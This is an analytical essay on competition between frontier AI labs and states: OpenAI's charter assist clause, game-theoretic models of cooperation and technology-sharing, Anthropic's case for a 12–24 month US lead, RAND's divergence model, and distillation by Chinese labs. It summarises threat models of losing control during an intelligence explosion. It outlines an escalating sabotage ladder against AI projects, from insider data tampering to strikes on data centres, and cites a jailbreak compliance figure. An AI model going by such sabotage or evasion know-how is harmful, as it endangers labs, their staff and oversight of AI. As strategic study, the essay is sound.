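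The promise also applies only if a rival comes close to AGI "before we do". Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." If Brockman is right, no rival can get there first, and the promise has lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials didn't show that Astra meets the charter's definition. They left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks and its closest measure of that definition.

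Investors are the other obstacle. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as two ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It has since sought a stock market valuation of around $1 trillion, and few investors would pay that for a company they expected to stop competing.

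Investors may have limited legal say, however. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) reached with OpenAI over the restructuring, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The charter puts the assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety", so a director could reasonably argue that carrying it out is a safety decision. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain also found that all but one of the directors of the nonprofit that controls the company sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's own stake is worth close to $200 billion, much of which it would presumably lose if OpenAI stopped competing.

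Competition law might be an obstacle even if everyone were willing. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. An agreement to stop competing with one particular rival would invite a similar suit.

### The clause in 2026

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman didn't mention the charter or any promise to assist a rival. The closest he came was to say he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the 2018 promise because it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.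 It is also broader in one respect, since it could apply while OpenAI is in the lead.

The charter is still on OpenAI's website with the step-aside clause intact, and the agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish it as a description of the principles it will use to pursue its mission. Euronews therefore went beyond the evidence when it took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the agreement doesn't explain what would count as breaking the clause. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission written into the company's certificate of incorporation, but this requirement doesn't mention the 2018 charter.

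OpenAI's later statements fit the same pattern. The public policy agenda it released in June (OpenAI, 2026) starts from the five new principles and leaves out the charter. A few days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, which is closer to the 2026 plans to slow down together than to the 2018 promise. Altman had said in April that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he did not explain why he left out the promise. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stands by the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to act on it. A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise until OpenAI answers.

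### What makes developers cooperate

A year after OpenAI published the charter, three of its researchers examined when such promises might hold. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a game in which each company can cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defect by cutting it to go faster. They identify five factors that make cooperation likelier:

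- high trust, meaning confidence that the other company will cooperate;
- shared upside, a large benefit when both cooperate;
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates while the other defects;
- low advantage, a small gain for a company that defects while the other cooperates;
- shared downside, a bad result when both defect.

Some invented payoffs for one lab show how these interact.

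| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab cooperates** | 60 | 20 |
| **Lab defects** | 50 | 30 |

If the lab thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 60p + 20(1 − p) and defecting is worth 50p + 30(1 − p), so the lab should cooperate if p is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% if the lab would get 0 instead of 20 when it cooperates and its rival defects. If defecting against a cooperative rival brings 80 instead of 50, the lab does better by defecting even when it is certain that the rival will cooperate.

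A near-decisive lead raises that payoff, at least for a lab that expects to secure the lead by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder between close frontrunners, because each has more to gain from pulling ahead while the other is careful. They cite OpenAI's clause as a way a company might try to avoid such a race. Repeated dealings help cooperation because a company can punish a cheat later, but they warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a one-off game.

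By these factors, the clause's weakness is exposure, because a lab that has stopped its own work and sent its people to help a competitor can't easily start again if the competitor breaks the deal. The lab would do better to get something in return that keeps it close enough to resume the race.

### The IAEA solution

Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain of this kind in *The IAEA Solution*. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. The players are two states, a leader and a laggard, although the research could happen inside companies whose technology a state can control. Over a series of periods, both try to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race.

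1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states.
3. Any discovery that takes the frontier further has some chance of being the breakthrough. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.
4. If the breakthrough hasn't come, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

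Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The leading state keeps the whole benefit of a discovery only it knows about, and it gives up part of that benefit when it shares the discovery with the laggard. But the laggard can use what it receives without repeating the leader's accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant, but it keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. The leader gets a guaranteed win, the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

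Whether both prefer this to a race depends on the size of the gap. In one numerical example, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The paper doesn't give the laggard's odds of winning an all-out race, but they can be calculated from those two rates.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's odds in a race | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Outcome |
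|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Stop | Share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | 17% or less | Stop | Keep everything | Race |

In one version of the model, a deal to share progress in return for restraint works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three, the leader has too little to fear from the laggard to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough for the laggard to keep researching however far behind it is. In other versions, the deal works at more than one gap or at none.

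High stakes can help the bargain succeed. In the example, the loser of the race suffers a harm of 4 in every later period. If that harm is only 1, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader doesn't fear losing enough to share anything, even though the laggard would accept.

Paying the laggard to stop is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so eventually the leader can stop paying without fear of being overtaken. The laggard can foresee this and would rejoin the race first. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may never start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard can still credibly threaten to rejoin the race. Sharing can also work in two extensions of the model that add secrecy, though for fewer parameter values than if both sides could see everything. In one, the laggard can research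 in secret. In the other, it can't see the leader's discoveries and gets technology on a fixed schedule instead.

The real-world evidence comes from the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers at first wanted only a ban. Countries without the bomb objected to being permanently denied what others had, and in 1967 the superpowers began adding guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, since several countries were close enough to the bomb to be worth a concession. They acknowledge that one historian, Dane Swango, rejects this reading of the treaty, and that some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The superpowers also already had the bomb. They were sharing a lesser technology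 after winning the important race, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required the leader to give up the bomb itself. A lab close to a decisive lead would have to make its deal before knowing whether it had won.

### Why a near-decisive leader may refuse

The simplest reason is that a leader whose follower is very unlikely to catch up gains little by sharing, as the bottom row of the table shows. But a near-decisive lead can be narrow. A lab could be a single discovery ahead and still expect that discovery to decide the race. The follower may then be the one to refuse, since it is close enough to win.

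A less obvious reason is that the leader in the model can never believe it is close to the breakthrough. Each discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough, so the states in the example always expect to need ten more discoveries, however many they have already made. Stafford and Trager list a low chance of a breakthrough from any one discovery among the conditions for the Goldilocks effect.

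Suppose instead that both states knew the next discovery would be the breakthrough. A laggard two discoveries behind, where the bargain worked before, would now win a race only about 7% of the time instead of 24%. That is well below the 17% at which the leader already preferred to share nothing. The leader also doesn't have to share the last discovery, so the laggard would get nothing more for staying out of the race, and only the cost of research and the risk of accidents would deter it from entering. A leader that expected the laggard to defect at the end would have less reason to keep sharing earlier.

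In the model, a leader will still share at any gap if the expected harm from accidents is high relative to the value of ordinary discoveries, because sharing keeps the follower from experimenting. This motive weakens close to the end, when there are fewer experiments left to prevent. But the model assumes that accidents are equally harmful at every stage. If they become much worse as systems grow more capable, even a leader that is certain to win could have good reason to share its progress with a distant follower in exchange for the follower stopping.

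## Anthropic's case for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months

The leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares technology with its rival in exchange for restraint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, recommends nearly the opposite. Anthropic wants the US government to cut Chinese labs off from advanced chips and American models, so that by 2028 the best American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead. This is the strongest current argument for denying progress to a rival, partly because Anthropic claims that a bigger lead would make cooperation on safety easier.

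### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios. In the first, the US has tightened its controls and its lead in computing power keeps growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028, Chinese labs can't match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write the rules for advanced AI and fix weaknesses in their software. In the second, the US has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them in its economy and armed forces faster than the US deploys its own, and Chinese firms sell cheap, good-enough AI to poorer countries.

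Anthropic's argument that policy can determine which of these futures occurs depends on America's advantage in chips. It cites one analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites forecasts that America will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington strengthens its restrictions. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs keep up because they smuggle chips, rent them in data centres abroad, and distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Renting works because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use.

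Anthropic therefore wants more money for enforcement, and tighter limits on foreign data-centre access and chipmaking equipment. It suggests a law making clear that this kind of distillation is illegal, and suggests that American labs share more information about it with each other and with the government. It also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers have fewer customers.

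For a rough sense of how ambitious the target is, suppose Chinese labs start six months behind and American labs keep up a constant pace for two years. The Chinese labs would finish 12 months behind if they progressed at three-quarters of the American pace, and 24 months behind if they progressed at a quarter of it. A 12-month lead seems attainable if chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks. A 24-month lead would require something close to a collapse of Chinese AI research, or a sharp acceleration in America that Chinese labs couldn't share.

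*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) concludes that leads in AI don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Anthropic would reply that leads don't last because rivals get around the controls. The narrowing gap is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether a lead would last if the controls worked.

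### Whose lead it is, and who gains from it

The lead Anthropic wants to lock in is America's lead over China, so its target could be met even if Anthropic fell behind OpenAI and Google. It wants to withhold computing power and access to models from China. The paper gives American labs no reason to hide their findings from one another, and under its proposal on distillation, they would share more. A lab that cited the paper to justify secrecy towards its domestic competitors would be misusing it.

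Anthropic would nonetheless benefit from these policies. Chip controls handicap some of its competitors, action against distillation protects its main product, and export promotion enlarges its market. In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

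*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. That is a little unfair to the 2028 paper, which addresses the objections that controls will push China to build its own chips or find cleverer methods. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips long before the controls, and that labs need computing power to discover cleverer methods. It says much less about what else China might do if it believed it was about to fall permanently behind.

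### Would a bigger lead help safety talks?

Anthropic gives two reasons for locking in an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The first is that with Chinese labs close behind, American labs feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. The second is that the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it were far ahead.

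The first reason is sound but limited, because a lead over China relieves only the pressure from China. In the good scenario, several American labs still share the frontier. Bostrom's six months of slack would then belong to the country as a whole, and any lab that slowed down alone would be overtaken by another American lab. Somebody would have to make the American labs slow down together. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), three weeks later Anthropic itself called on the major labs to slow down or pause, in a report published on 4 June which warned that AI could be designing its own successors within two years. The Fudan commentary calls the timing suspicious, since Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

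The second reason is weaker. Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. This evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese labs would become more careful if they fell further behind. A lab that is short of chips and falling behind probably has fewer resources for testing.

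The history of nuclear weapons doesn't help Anthropic's case either. The superpowers failed to agree while America had its monopoly, and signed a treaty once each could destroy the other. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leader that is too far ahead shares nothing because it doesn't fear its rivals. Anthropic expects the lead to give America leverage over China, but doesn't say what America would offer in return for restraint. The obvious offer is chips. Anthropic could turn out to be right if America built a lead and then traded some of it for restraint it could verify, but America would have less reason to trade the more permanent its lead looked.

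### When a head start grows by itself

Anthropic has become more confident that a lead in AI could last. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that chip controls had become even more important after the success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he wrote that it was unclear whether an American monopoly on the best models would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that self-improving AI would make a temporary lead durable. The 2028 paper argues more confidently that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that as AI takes over the research, this cycle speeds up until the lead in computing power becomes a durable lead in AI. This conflicts with Anthropic's claim that the competition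 has no finish line, because if a lead compounds this way, there must be a point after which the loser can't recover.

RAND has built the most explicit model of how this could happen. It tracks three gaps between a leading economy and a following one: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. A head start becomes a "decisive economic advantage" when these gaps widen one another faster than the follower can close them by imitation. The term describes an economy pulling away, and RAND says it doesn't imply the power to coerce anyone.

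Once the head start is over and while hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the core of the model:

change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

If *a* and *d* are negative, each gap would close by itself as the follower copies the leader. The number *b* measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI encourage wider use. The economies converge only if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d* is larger than *b* × *c*.

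Suppose, for illustration, that *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If *b* and *c are both 0.1, then *ad* (0.04) is larger than *bc* (0.01), and the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, *bc* rises to 0.09 and the gaps grow by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies as fast as before. RAND calls this a flywheel, in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use.

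The leader can also pull away if *a* is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up building still better AI. RAND calls this an intelligence explosion. The leader can pull away in a third way if a shortage of chips limits how widely it can use its AI. It can then spend its extra income on more chips, use AI more, learn more and earn more. The poorer follower can't match this spending, so the shortage protects the leader.

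RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. Investment adjusted quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Leader's head start | Economies converge (fast / slow investment) | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years (fast / slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
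| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs the economies drift apart more slowly, and the leader is on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

In the middle column, whether the economies converge hardly depends on the length of the head start. Extending the lead from 6 months to 24 makes an extreme outcome more likely where the gaps were going to widen anyway, but it doesn't make a lead last if it would otherwise have faded.

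The table also doesn't show that permanent dominance is likely. RAND drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which built an intelligence explosion into about five-eighths of the runs. Given RAND's other ranges, all of those runs have to diverge. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had an explosion. RAND's counts imply that nearly four in five runs with an explosion reach a hundredfold gap, while only about one in twenty of the other runs do and more than half of them converge.

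Even with an explosion, the hundredfold gap takes about ten years on average to appear. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out alliances and most political responses. The model is better evidence about which feedback loops matter than about how likely any of them is.

### Self-improvement, and a follower with the latest model

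So nearly everything depends on whether the benefits of AI that improves AI stay with the lab that develops it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such AI might widen a lead. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A leader that started six months before its rival would then make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival began. The rival would still be only six months behind on the calendar, which illustrates Kokotajlo's distinction between a lead in time and a lead in ideas. But those six months might be enough if the leader can use its advantage quickly.

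In Whitfill's GPT-8 example, the follower gets around this because the leader's progress is stored in its latest model. This is a good argument that a follower with access to that model can catch up, but a weaker one that it will pull ahead, since the leader also has GPT-8, had it first, and probably has more chips to run it on. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's computing power can run roughly an eleventh as many AI researchers.

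To get its top value for *a*, RAND assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation and leaks. The last figure is a guess, and if Whitfill is right that followers can routinely get the latest model, the true figure could be close to zero. The intelligence explosion would then boost both economies without opening much of a gap between them.

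Keeping the best model in-house protects the lead a lab gains from self-improvement, but it works against the other two loops RAND describes, which need wide use and the income it brings. Anthropic wants American AI to spread around the world but not to reach Chinese labs. Those aims conflict whenever a Chinese lab can pose as a customer, and the paper doesn't recommend that American labs resolve this by keeping their best models off the market.

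### Theft, and what winning would be worth

A follower can also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this alone makes a huge lead unlikely. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. Reaching level four or five would take far longer than a few months. They admit that AI might eventually help defenders more than thieves, and a thief still needs the chips and skill to use what it steals. Chip controls would therefore keep some of their value even if every model leaked.

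They also question whether being first would be enough. A system at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a leader would need a very large gap, rather than the single decisive level of capability that people often imagine. Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would provide that gap depends on how fast capabilities improve.

An intelligence explosion is the most obvious way a lab could gain a decisive lead, since it could open a large gap quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the system, and that people are most likely to lose control when development is very fast and incautious. This is only a partly convincing reason for a lab to expect no advantage. The risk of losing control lowers the expected value of winning, but a lab that trusts its own safety work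 will discount that risk.

### Why a rival might attack first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. People who favor racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions hold, China should regard an American project as a threat to its existence and consider attacking it before it is finished. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and the race gains America little, but security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to use force.

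Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might show restraint and reject each one. China might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and America wouldn't need to race either. America might hide how close it is, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. Anthropic's plan would remove this last reason, because it is meant to create a lead that China can't close.

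In one set of RAND simulations, the follower restricts the leader's computing power and infrastructure once the leader is five times richer. Without an intelligence explosion, medium-strength measures prevent the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases. With an intelligence explosion, they prevent it in only 6% of cases, and the strongest measures prevent it in 12%. Acting earlier raises the success rate of the strongest measures to about 25%. A government that took these results seriously would want to act while the lead was still small and the evidence still poor.

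The trap is weaker than it looks, because a state may be unsure whether a rival's lead will be decisive. The Soviet Union lived with an American nuclear monopoly for four years and responded by catching up. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI will ever be decisive, or trust their nuclear weapons to protect them even if it is. Anthropic's plan is also milder than the superintelligence project Katzke and Futerman have in mind. Still, its language about locking in a lead during a "breakaway opportunity" is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

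Both critiques of racing end in a table of payoffs, and the most important number is the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is better for a side that thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would be 50%. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did.

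Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give racing alone a value of 3, the same as each side gets if neither races. Each side gets 1 if both race, and a side that is left behind gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because in their table racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. To make the case for holding back, they would need to lower the value of racing alone a little further or rely on their separate argument that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. A near-decisive lead raises the value of racing alone again, at least for a leader that expects to control its system and survive its rival's reaction.

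### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rivals will want to stop a bid for dominance, and they try to base stability on that threat. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under it, states don't seek a monopoly on superintelligence because they expect others to disable any project that does.

The attacks they describe grow more serious. First, spies read a lab's messages. Then bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with training data, or hackers secretly make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants come next, followed by missiles aimed at data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles will rarely be necessary, because data centres are so vulnerable to the milder methods. A buried data centre would take three to five times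 as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

This kind of deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy, and that a single unknown flaw in an office chat program or a phone would be enough. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI system could inspect a data centre's code and report only whether the site is building a dangerous new model.

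Observation is the weakest part of the scheme. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers. Training runs also go wrong by themselves, which helps saboteurs avoid detection but means the victim may not realize anyone has punished it. *Against racing to AGI* raises the opposite danger, that a state wrongly concludes its rival is training a breakthrough system in some building and fires missiles at it. That mistake is more likely if labs hide their work. And if AI makes labs much harder to hack, missiles may be the only threat left. Better algorithms also reduce the need for large data centres, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this kind of deterrence to work only temporarily, at best. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either, and hope states will use it to agree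 on verification.

The threat of sabotage gives a leader a reason to disclose how capable its systems are, even if it keeps its methods secret. A leader can calm its rival by showing that its lead is modest, but revealing a near-decisive lead would provoke an attack, so a leader that far ahead has the strongest reason to stay silent. Its rival may therefore take silence as a sign of a near-decisive lead, much as Flerov inferred a secret bomb program from the missing physics papers in 1942.

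## How followers keep up with the leader

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese lab, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions on theirs. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people concluded that China had caught up, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk.

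American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several labs followed within months, including the Chinese lab DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 was trained with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the o1 figure is largely guesswork.

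In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power. They didn't, but Heim's reasoning explains how a follower can stay close with far fewer chips. Training a flagship model takes only a fraction of a lab's chips, so a shortage affects the quality of a country's best model less than it affects how many copies the country can run and how many experiments it can try.

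### How large the gap is

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A lab that thinks it is close to a decisive lead would want to know the forward-looking gap, but would have to forecast it. The two gaps are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace, but if the leader has just sped up, the backward-looking gap makes the follower seem closer than it is.

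Epoch AI applies the backward-looking method to an index that combines many tests. It has compared Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute applied the method to open-weight models' cybersecurity abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, used scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

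| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, all-round index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, all-round index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | The open-weight model GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
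| Raschka, December 2026 | The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | About 3 months |

The rows measure slightly different things, though they overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Some Chinese labs keep their strongest models closed, and Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. AISI found GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai), about four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* points to a larger gap, citing the independent evaluator METR, which rated the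 Chinese model Kimi K2 from November 2025 about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model more than eight months older.

Raschka's three months also looks small given the gap in scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on Artificial Analysis's main index and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. The three months and the 18-point gap can both be right if American models improved unusually fast in the autumn. In that case, American models were at 47 just three months earlier, but the Chinese labs may need much longer than that to reach 65.

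All these comparisons date models by their public release, which probably makes the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The release dates are four months apart, but the American lab had the capability seven months before the Chinese lab. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. To account for this, it adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month gap, though the two months are a personal estimate.

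Nobody has agreed on how many months of a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

### What a follower gets from the leader

ChinaTalk describes Chinese labs as drafting, like a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind.

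The most discussed way for a follower to keep up is distillation, in which it trains its model on a stronger model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. American labs at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as hard mathematics problems, and learns by trial and error. This now takes more than half of their computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. A follower can copy the successful attempts without spending computing power on the failed ones. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model.

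Distillation has limits, however. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, they kept only some of its skill. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of advanced science questions, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Beren (2026), drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the big improvements come from the reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", with huge gains in skills for which a lab has no training process of its own.

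Followers also save money on training material. Labs at the frontier pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material to more labs at a much lower price. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical labs waits and pays a tenth of the price, so it gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else. A leader can't prevent this by guarding its own models, because the material comes from suppliers who want more customers.

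Knowing that a method works is valuable too, as it was with the atomic bomb. A lab that sees a rival succeed can commit effort to an approach it would otherwise have considered a gamble. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Selling a product shows rivals that the method works, even if the lab publishes nothing about how. But a follower that learned every detail on release day would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

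Published papers, gossip and job moves spread the details, but they help leaders as well as followers. Epoch AI notes that rich labs read the work of poorer ones and can hire their best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The spread of details therefore speeds up the whole field more than it helps followers catch up.

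Stealing a frontier model could close the gap faster than any of these, but the estimates of how much followers gain from the leader's work don't seem to include a successful theft.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) called this the most detailed of the disclosures by the three leading American labs. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and tests software by itself.

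In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. This was about 11 times the February total, but some of the increase may reflect better detection. Alibaba alone had collected 151 million in three months, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks.

Coding is an attractive target because a follower can check copied code by running it rather than trusting the model that wrote it. It is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, since much AI research is writing software.

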